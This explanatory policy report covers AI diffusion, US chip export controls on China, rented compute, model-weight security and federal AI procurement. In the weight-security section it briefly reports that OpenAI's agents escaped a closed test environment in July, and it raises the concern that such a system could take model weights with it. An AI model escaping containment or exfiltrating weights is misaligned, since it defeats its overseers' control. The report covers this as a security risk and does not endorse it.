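According to the US Census Bureau, about 18 percent of American firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22 percent in July 2026. At that rate, about half a percentage point a month, it would take more than four and a half more years to reach half of all firms. This is not a forecast, because new technologies often spread faster after a slow start. The measure also gives a two-person plumbing business the same weight as a national bank.

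Companies find it easier to use AI than to profit from it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 percent. In a separate survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three.

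Programmers took up AI early, so their work shows where the gains can be lost. Anthropic found that the share of projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its Claude Code tool average 20 hours a week with it. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. If both percentages apply to the same developers, they did more than twice as much coding for each release as before.

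The pattern resembles Anthropic's, where the amount of code rose eightfold and the pace of progress about doubled. In both cases, AI sped up one step, but the rest of the process limited the overall gain. AI also does worse on longer tasks. Anthropic's Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude, found that the success rate falls as the time a person would need for the task increases.

These figures support the diffusion view's account of the present, but executives who have seen no effect so far cannot know what a much better model would do. Several of the surveys also cover years when AI agents were weak or did not exist.

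### Fast in the laboratory, slow in the economy

Both processes can run at once. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The research loop can accelerate even if only narrow capabilities improve. Computers can easily check the results of many narrow tasks, so AI may improve at these first. A laboratory could then make several years' progress on research problems in a few months while the rest of the economy hardly changed. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

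The speedup might also be brief. Suppose AI improves the code that runs on the chips, and this code already achieves half of the maximum possible efficiency. Its efficiency can then at most double. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down again unless AI also learned to improve the harder parts of development. But a system with narrow skills might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

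The two processes also affect each other. Revenue from customers helps to pay for chips, so weak adoption could eventually slow progress at the frontier. For now, outside investors cover most of what laboratories spend because they expect future earnings. Politics could also slow progress, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The choice between policies is therefore less stark than the one between beliefs. Flat earnings at large companies are no reason to leave model weights poorly protected, because a thief would be after the laboratory's research ability. A twofold speed-up at Anthropic also doesn't justify postponing training for officials, who will have trouble using even today's models well. Chip exports are harder to decide, since the same processors can speed up a rival's research or serve its ordinary businesses.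 If acceleration stays narrow, denying chips protects an advantage in areas such as cyber operations but may do little to change the balance of economic output.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters answer different questions. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, participants estimated the chance that the rate of growth in effective compute, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier predictions. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Such a system could exist without tripling the pace of progress, so these forecasts don't necessarily conflict, but they imply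 very different levels of urgency.

Recent events have favoured the people who expected faster progress. Zvi writes that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Zvi thinks a simple extrapolation would put AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation would rely on one company's partly secret data, and METR concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

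Predictions about technology have also been more reliable than predictions about its effects. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor consider his technical predictions eerily accurate, but say his predictions about society mostly got even the direction wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* reports that he has accepted this. METR's findings make it harder to maintain Narayanan and Kapoor's own 2025 claim that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

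No one has shown how to narrow this range soon, and preparations take years whichever view is right. Even the superforecasters' 8 percent is a high probability for an event that could leave a country permanently behind, so a government has reason to secure and monitor its laboratories now. Clark's 60 percent leaves a 40 percent chance that people will still be directing AI research at the end of 2028. A country that put off adoption until then would lose more than two years of learning to use the models it already has.

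## Whether chip controls and security preserve a lead

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, but in late 2026 researchers in both countries put the best American models only about six months ahead, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Supporters of export controls credit the controls for the gap in computing power. How well that gap protects a lead in models depends on how many chips China can make, rent or smuggle, and on whether its developers can copy an American model instead of building an equally good one themselves.

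### How the controls work

US export controls on chips set a performance threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic it can do per second. Anyone shipping a chip above the threshold to China needs a licence. BIS can apply a presumption of denial, which means it refuses nearly every application, or it can judge each one separately.

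A ban on chip sales would achieve little if China could make equivalent chips itself, so the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands have tightened their rules too, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland. The Dutch company ASML has restricted sales to China of its best lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Without them, China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, has struggled to advance beyond the class of chip that Nvidia last used in 2020. American rules also bar Chinese designers from ordering advanced AI chips from foreign factories. Since December 2024, the rules have also covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

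In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2025) describes the aim of chip controls as hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. The compute used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a developer whose chip supply doesn't grow soon falls behind. It must train smaller models or spend longer training each one, and it can test fewer ideas and serve fewer customers.

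Chip controls also have a purpose under the diffusion view, because a shortage of chips limits how many customers AI companies can serve. Every chatbot answer and every step a coding agent takes uses a processor. A country short of chips has to ration AI, charge more for it or make do with weaker models, however well it trains its workforce. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. China has about four times as many people, so the United States has roughly 30 times as much compute per person. The practical difference is smaller, because American data centres serve customers all over the world and Chinese companies rent computing abroad.

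Scarcity can also push a country towards adoption. Kyle Chan testified to the House select committee on China that Chinese policymakers and companies focus more on efficient models, wide use and links with the physical world than on reaching AGI, partly because large-scale compute and capital are hard to get. Efficient models need fewer chips per user, so controls meant to slow China at the frontier may have helped make its AI cheap to deploy.

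### Four years of changing rules

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, traces how the US has tightened the rules since 2022, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains the latest changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS bans sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits and widens their scope |
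| January 2025 | The AI diffusion rule sorts countries into tiers, requires licences worldwide and adds a control on model weights |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier rules |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | The United States allows H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review of the more powerful H200 |
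| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies and formally rescinds the diffusion rule |

The diffusion rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after May 2025, the date often given for its repeal. BIS never enforced it, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Mint reports that shelving the rule left Chinese companies free to rent Nvidia chips in other countries, a practice that became one of their main sources of compute.

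### The H200 decision

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, but it has more than six times the processing power of the H20. In January 2026, a month after Trump's decision to allow sales, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with individual review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists two conditions besides the cap at half of US sales, the customer checks and the 25 percent charge: exports must not reduce the supply available to American customers, and the chips must go through independent testing in the United States. Because the chips enter the country for testing, the government can collect its 25 percent as a tariff. The cap is tied to US sales, so the number of chips allowed rises with American demand.

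McGuire tried to measure how much of its advantage the United States was, in Sullivan's words, giving away. He assumed Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026, about 9 percent of the company's output by computing power. That would give China more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating. According to Brookings, Sullivan and Feldman argued that if superintelligence is achievable, the United States should restrict every layer of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce the rules, because rivals could not quickly imitate the technology.

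Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, replied that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that shutting American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. The argument is about software as well as revenue, because developers who write code for Nvidia's chips have less reason to help fix problems with Huawei's.

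China then let in so few chips that the decision tested neither side's predictions. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

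By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials reportedly accepted some H200s for training models but wanted companies to run the models on Chinese processors where possible. On mainland China's unofficial market, the price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to about $900,000, a sign that Chinese companies wanted more of the chips than the US and Chinese governments allowed.

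On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In the previous quarter, it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family. That figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile estimate, because 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would cost only $4,000 each, about a tenth of the price of a newer Nvidia chip. Either Nvidia did not count most of them in that quarter's sales, or the estimate, which came from two unnamed people, is too high. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. The halt may not last, because Huang, the strongest advocate of selling to China, was away from the company at the time but returned 11 days after his departure.

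The checks on chip buyers look weak. The Commerce Department approved a buyer called New Matrix, whose registered address near Beijing was an empty building when *The New York Times* visited. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that New Matrix's owners have ties to a private equity firm under US restrictions. Two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front, though nobody has shown where its chips would have gone.

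### Rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that US companies were barred from selling them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which are newer and more powerful than the H200. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress estimated that such rentals supplied 24 percent of China's AI compute in 2026.

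The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 H200s, so Tencent's deal alone would have far exceeded the limit. Operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among linked data centres. Those that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 2027, to obtain a licence or stop. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies.

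BIS exempts computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or videos for viewers. It is thus trying to block the training of advanced models without disrupting ordinary business. Inspectors will find the distinction hard to apply because Alibaba and ByteDance both run large shopping and video services and develop frontier models.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power is not an export, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, giving it authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, but it had not become law when BIS acted. A company challenging the rule could ask why BIS had wanted a new law if it already had the authority. The agency's announcement, BIS (2026),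 says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided.

Enforcement depends on a small staff. In 2025, BIS had eight export-control officers worldwide to check where chips had gone, only one of whom covered Southeast Asia. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress approves the money. The rule had some immediate impact. A day after it took effect, the Malaysian arm of a company that provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing gave up a deposit to cancel a $49 million land purchase. But some people in the industry expect small operators with only Chinese customers to smuggle their chips into China rather than look for new clients.

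China may also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, and its trade truce with the United States expires in January 2027. El Espectador's *Restricciones de EE.UU. a chips de IA presentan un dilema a Xi* describes an unspoken bargain behind the truce, in which the United States would add no new technology restrictions and China would keep supplying critical minerals. American chipmakers and arms manufacturers need those minerals whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming.

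### How much the controls have held China back

Before the controls, China accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue, by McGuire's figures. If it had kept buying at that rate, it would probably have well over its current 10 percent of the world's AI compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts rented chips, estimates that China can use about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Much of that comes from smuggling and from rentals that the new rule restricts. David Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, cites an even lower estimate of Chinese production than Epoch AI's.

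| Measure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output of compute in 2026, compared with Nvidia's | Under 4% | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's output of compute in 2026, compared with that of the United States | 1–2% | Institute for Progress, cited by Feith |
| Compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | Equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled share of China's compute by the end of 2025 | About a third | Epoch AI |
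| Smuggled share of China's compute in 2026 | 22% | Institute for Progress, cited by Mint |
| Rented share of China's compute in 2026 | 24% | Institute for Progress, cited by Mint |

The smuggling figures are the least certain because they depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. At the top of Epoch AI's range, most of China's compute at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled. Even the central estimate implies that many chips got past the controls. The controls still forced Chinese companies to pay more, wait longer and rely on suppliers who could disappear.

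A rough calculation based on the gap in chips suggests that Chinese models would be 15 to 17 months behind American ones, but the usual estimate is only six. The calculation assumes that the largest model a country can train grows in line with its total compute, and that the compute for frontier training runs doubles every six months. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States has 7.2 times as much compute as China, which equals about 17 months of growth. ChinaTalk's higher figure for China reduces this to about 15 months.

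Chinese developers make up for much of their disadvantage in chips. They may do so by concentrating on efficient designs, using published research, or training their models on the answers of American ones. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, so the gap in total compute is larger than the gap in what each country can devote to a single model.

The same method gives a rough upper limit for what the November rule could add. If China lost all its rented compute and replaced none of it, it would fall back by about two and a half months. If smuggling stopped as well, the delay would be a little over five months. A few months at the right moment could be decisive for someone who expects an intelligence explosion. On the diffusion view, the direct effect is that Chinese companies would have up to a quarter less computing power for all their uses of AI. The Institute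 for Progress had expected the rented share to grow to almost a third by the end of 2027, so China's loss could grow over time.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitution

Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Critics of export controls consider this the predictable result of keeping Nvidia out of China, because without a better foreign competitor, Huawei gains customers, money and the practical experience it needs to improve.

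Supporters of the controls answer that China was going to replace foreign chips anyway. Kyle Chan describes a government aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The H200 case supports their argument. McGuire had written that China's refusal to import the weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips, but when China got permission to buy H200s, it left most of them in Hong Kong. If Beijing prefers domestic chips that strongly, looser American rules will not win back the market Nvidia has lost. But the controls may have strengthened that preference. Washington cut off H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, which gave Chinese officials a good reason not to depend on Nvidia.

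China's AI chip output remains small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its latest, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of Nvidia's 2022 H100. Huawei's projected 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's to 23 million. The H200s in Hong Kong, if there are 600,000 of them, would add two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output.

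High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and half use a slower kind that is easier to obtain. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling in ten times the domestic supply of this memory in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

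Forecasts of Huawei's production have been too low before. In December 2025, McGuire treated production of 800,000 chips that year as an extreme assumption, but Epoch AI now considers that figure the best estimate. Yet Nvidia's output has grown so fast that Huawei's share for 2026 is still about the 4 percent that McGuire calculated for his extreme case. The longer-range forecasts also assume that China will not have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, and they would be far too low if it developed them sooner.

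The evidence on whether Chinese chips can train competitive models is mixed. According to Brookings, the Chinese company Zhipu produced GLM-5, an open-source model with coding abilities similar to those of American models, entirely on domestic chips. But according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and the company ran most of its existing services on Western hardware. The software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips for at least the next few years when they can get them. Domestic chips thus let China keep competing if foreign supplies stop, though they are harder to use.

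### Stolen weights and copied answers

Chip controls slow a rival that has to train its own models. But a rival that steals the weights of an American model avoids the training run and the experiments that led up to it, so it can do a great deal with the chips it already has.

Weight security also fails differently from chip controls. If smugglers get one chip in five past inspectors, the controls still stop the other four, whereas a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once. The stolen model will fall behind as the leader releases better ones, but on the intelligence-explosion view, the thief may already have used it to speed up their own research.

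A model that could automate AI research would be among the most valuable targets in the world, so a laboratory that expects to build one needs level 5 on RAND's scale of security levels, which should stop even the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. If AI's value comes mainly from slow, widespread use, theft by a foreign state does less damage, and level 3 may be enough to keep out criminals who would misuse the model.

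Amodei's June 2026 proposal and that year's White House Accord do not show which of RAND's security levels any company has now reached. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July also raised the concern that a system able to leave a closed test environment might be able to take model weights with it.

When BIS rescinded the diffusion rule, it also removed the rule's export control on model weights. The licence requirement could have limited the countries where companies keep copies of their models, though it would not have stopped a thief. The government can still restrict a particular model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026, but its standing rules now control chips more tightly than the models that run on them.

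Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers, which it can collect by posing as an ordinary customer and sending large numbers of questions. In April 2026, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" theft of know-how from American laboratories, according to The Spectator Australia's *China's theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* (2026). The accusation does not establish how much the Chinese models gained. A company can close suspicious accounts or keep its best model for internal use, but restricting access reduces the model's contribution to the economy, so here protecting a lead does conflict with adoption.

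Distillation could also help explain why researchers observe a lag of only six months when the shares of compute imply 15 to 17. If it does, taking away China's rented chips may widen the American lead by less than two and a half months, because Chinese developers can still learn from each new American model that goes on sale.

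## Whether governments can speed adoption

Adoption policies are useful only if governments can change how fast organisations take up AI, which supporters of these policies often assume. US federal agencies are a favourable test case, because a president can give them orders but can usually only encourage private employers. In April 2025, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office said that agencies had a widening gap in AI adoption, which he blamed on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes (White House, 2025).

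### One purchase from start to finish

Federal agencies depend on outside suppliers for most of the AI systems they put into full use. Contractors were involved in 72 percent of those whose origins agencies described, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). For example, a benefits office might want to buy software that reads medical records and recommends whether to grant a claim.

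The office first has to define what it needs, and few of its staff are likely to know what AI can do. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including a system that helps the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) assess benefit claims. Officials there said they had struggled to set criteria for choosing among bids because they lacked technical expertise.

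The office then needs money. Federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so officials must guess what AI will be able to do and what it will cost long before they can buy it. The Technology Modernization Fund, a shared fund for new projects, is more flexible, but it requires detailed multiyear plans, and agencies are generally expected to repay the money.

Awarding the contract can be the slowest step. Senior VA leaders told GAO that a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, can take two years to award. They blamed the required market research and an approval process that can last up to a year. They said that at this pace, agencies are no longer buying innovation. If the benefits office could not start on the contract until its budget year began, planning and contracting together would take three and a half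 years.

Before anyone can use the software, an official must also accept its security risk by granting an "authorisation to operate". Cloud services usually also go through FedRAMP, a government-wide security review. Both processes suit software that seldom changes, but AI developers update their models constantly. The authorisation rests on an assessment at one point in time, and a major update typically triggers another assessment.

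Problems with access to data may appear only after a system is bought. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that assesses disaster damage from aerial images, but could not share the results with state governments because its contract did not give it the right to. The benefits office would have to settle who owns the software's output and whether the supplier may train other models on veterans' records.

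Testing takes expertise too, because no universal tests exist for such varied systems. The office would need to test the software on past claims the supplier had never seen, and keep testing after launch in case accuracy declined. Once caseworkers start using the software, a survey asking claimants about it may need Paperwork Reduction Act approval, which takes six to nine months.

### What the 2025 rules changed

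The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers how they buy it. As the title of Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* suggests, the memoranda kept much of the Biden administration's approach, including chief AI officers and public lists of AI uses. The table includes other reforms from the same period.

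| Stage | What changed | What still causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Teams that combine technical, legal and purchasing staff | Shortage of technical experts |
| Budget | Congress renewed the Technology Modernization Fund after a two-month lapse | Planning starts 18 months ahead |
| Contract | More purchases through the General Services Administration (GSA); contracts based on results | Custom systems still need their own contracts |
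| Security | A quicker version of FedRAMP | Major updates can trigger new reviews |
| Data | Contract terms on ownership; no training on non-public data without consent | Agencies need experts to negotiate the terms |
| Testing | Tests before purchase where practicable; regular checks afterwards | No universal tests |
| Use | AI strategies, policies on generative AI and staff training | Staff have little time or incentive to train |

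The memoranda reduce agencies' work in some ways and add to it in others. M-25-21 directs agencies to let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept the risks of an AI use, which should reduce the number of signatures needed. It also requires a test and an impact assessment before an agency deploys "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The benefits software would count as high-impact. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them, so an agency can start a trial quickly but must complete the test and assessment before expanding it.

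It is too early to say how much time the new rules save. M-25-22 applies only to contracts that agencies put out to bid, renewed or extended from about the end of September 2025. GAO's sample contains no contract awarded after February 2025, so its examples describe the problems the memoranda were meant to solve. GAO called the purchasing guidance a good starting point but said each agency still had to write it into its own policies.

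GSA's bulk agreements had a faster effect. Under its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates a price and terms once for the whole government. In August 2025, it agreed deals with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that cost an agency $1 or less. These deals nearly eliminated the slowest step in buying a general chatbot. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in federal*.

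The benefits office could not buy its claims software this way, because a specialised system needs its own data, tests and safeguards. FEMA had this problem with an AI tool that helps communities plan for disasters. It used an existing contract because a new one would have missed its deadlines, but the existing contract did not let FEMA require the supplier to test the tool after the award. By February 2026, FEMA had stopped using the tool.

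### Access is not improvement

The 3.4 million figure counts people who could use the tools. In September 2026, GSA credited its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, but a discount saves money only on software an agency would otherwise have bought at the higher price. Neither figure measures whether veterans get their benefits sooner.

The lists of AI uses have similar limits. The number of reported uses rose by 69 percent in 2025, to five times the 2023 total. Five large agencies accounted for over half. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were still pilots or had not reached deployment. Clearer reporting instructions probably explain some of the growth. Agencies also count uses differently, and some listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI uses. The Small Business Administration published its first list only in March 2026, FedScoop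 reports, although a 2022 law requires one every year.

Judging agencies by their number of AI uses can reward them for keeping projects they should end. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tried software that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers, then retired it in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Ending the project was probably good management, but it lowered the number of AI uses. Officials didn't record what they had learned, although the information could have helped several other VA suicide-prevention projects.

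To find out whether the claims software worked, the benefits office could compare how long decisions took, how much each decision cost and how many were wrong, before and after the change. It would learn more by introducing the software in some regional offices first and comparing them with the rest. M-25-21 already requires the impact assessment for a high-impact system to estimate the system's benefits compared with existing processes. The evidence so far shows that governments can greatly speed up access to standard AI tools, but there is much less evidence that they can speed up improvements in public services.

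### Training and other limits on adoption

Public retraining programmes have a mixed record. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson and colleagues, 2017) reports on a large randomised study of US employment programmes, in which access to funded training did not raise earnings within 30 months, although individual help from staff did. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz and colleagues, 2022) found substantial gains from programmes that screen applicants and prepare them for jobs in particular industries. Both studies concern people looking for work or better jobs, so they are only indirect evidence about courses that teach an accountant or a benefits official to use AI. They still give governments a reason to prefer training tied to a specific job.

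Federal staff can already take AI courses through GSA, but Brookings found that they have limited incentive to do so on top of their other work. Brookings recommends setting aside time for training and rewarding it in annual evaluations. In a Thomson Reuters survey, 27 percent of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved. Unfamiliarity with AI may not be the main obstacle for these officials, who need a suitable approved tool and rules they understand more than an introductory course.

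The government also has a shortage of AI specialists, which it has made worse. Federal job listings that mentioned AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, during a Biden-era recruitment drive. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, agencies posted only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The Trump administration's staff cuts may also have removed some recent recruits, because employees on probation are easier to dismiss. By linking AI to job cuts, the administration could make the remaining staff reluctant to adopt labour-saving tools. It has since created the US Tech Force, which brings in specialists for two years. They help with immediate projects, but agencies will need other staff to maintain the systems after they leave.

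Private firms are harder for a government to influence. CSIS's *It’s Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption* compares AI with early cars. French and German engineers led the world, but cars remained a niche product in Europe because they were expensive and roads were poor.

Firms may lack skills, usable data, clarity about liability or the ability to reorganise their work. The evidence does not reliably show which of these limits matters most, and the answer surely differs between a hospital and a restaurant. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024), which uses US Census Bureau data, found that firms without AI most often considered it inapplicable to their business. Some may be right, but others may not know what AI could do for them, and an advisory service for small businesses could help these firms.

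Large companies can usually afford specialists and lawyers, so if they expand their use of AI and still see no effect on earnings, as many told McKinsey, the way they are organised is a likely cause. Governments can do little about that, because they cannot redesign a company's procedures from outside. They have much more control over liability, which they can clarify by law, and over some kinds of data, which they can publish in usable form. Training colleges can help with the shortage of ordinary engineers that Ding stresses, but they take years to produce graduates.

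### China's targets

China's "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, aims to raise use of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The United States has no comparable national target. China's government can also press companies to adopt AI more directly than the U.S. government can, especially the many companies it owns.

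The first deadline has not arrived, so nobody can yet judge the plan by its own goals. Reaching 70 percent would show that AI was widespread, but not that it had made work more productive. Officials and state-owned firms that have to meet a target may install AI where it is of little use. American licence counts have the same problem, but with less pressure to report good numbers. A fair comparison between the two countries would require data on costs, errors and output in similar organisations.

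### The costs of haste

Governments that buy AI systems faster can end up using unreliable ones to make important decisions. Failures of automated government systems in the Netherlands and Australia caused severe financial and psychological hardship, and the Dutch case contributed to the government's collapse. American agencies have not shown that they could prevent similar failures. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact AI uses these agencies had deployed by 2025 lacked some of the required information on managing risks. The agencies may have run tests they did not document, but outsiders cannot check.

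Agencies also have some freedom to decide which uses are high-impact. Between 2024 and 2025, 32 uses lost their special designation, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the stated reason was that the AI's output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. That could be formally true even if busy officials accept nearly all of the AI's recommendations.

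Dependence on a supplier develops more slowly. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, warned that OneGov's low prices would postpone the real costs. Once employees have built their routines around one chatbot, switching disrupts their work even if a rival's software is compatible, so their agency has less power to bargain over renewal. The problem is worse with specialised equipment. One supplier asked the Army for about $300,000 per vehicle per year to license AI targeting software for a new combat vehicle, a total of over $500 million a year. The Army could refuse because it did not yet depend on the product.

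GSA's next agreement with OpenAI reduces this risk in some ways. From 1 October 2026, agencies pay for what they use, at half price and with no minimum purchase, for 27 months. They can try another supplier without wasting a large subscription, and their bills will record how much they use ChatGPT. But an agency that builds ChatGPT into its daily work could face much higher bills when the discount ends.

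Haste can also weaken security. VA officials found that their department's standard contract wording did not adequately protect veterans' information in the claims system, so they worked on stronger terms. An office under orders to finish quickly might have signed the standard contract. Too much caution can weaken security too, because employees who cannot get an approved tool may paste sensitive records into an unapproved one. The sensible reform is to speed up reviews and repeat them when a system changes, because dropping them would remove the protection along with the delay.

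### When the buyer blocks adoption

In August 2025, GSA was offering Anthropic's Claude to all three branches of government for $1, with the stated aim of giving every federal employee access to advanced AI (GSA, 2025). By April 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company it had given that label. Brookings attributes the public dispute to perceived "woke AI", surveillance and the autonomous use of AI in warfare. According to press reports, the military had already used Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

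The designation is meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. When the Pentagon applies it to a model already in use, it can slow adoption considerably. Contractors may have to remove the model, adapt their software to another, and repeat tests and security reviews. Other agencies may hesitate to rely on a supplier that could become unacceptable for reasons unrelated to its product's quality. Officials have little reason to build their work around a tool when the purchasing system takes two years to approve it and can suddenly reject it.

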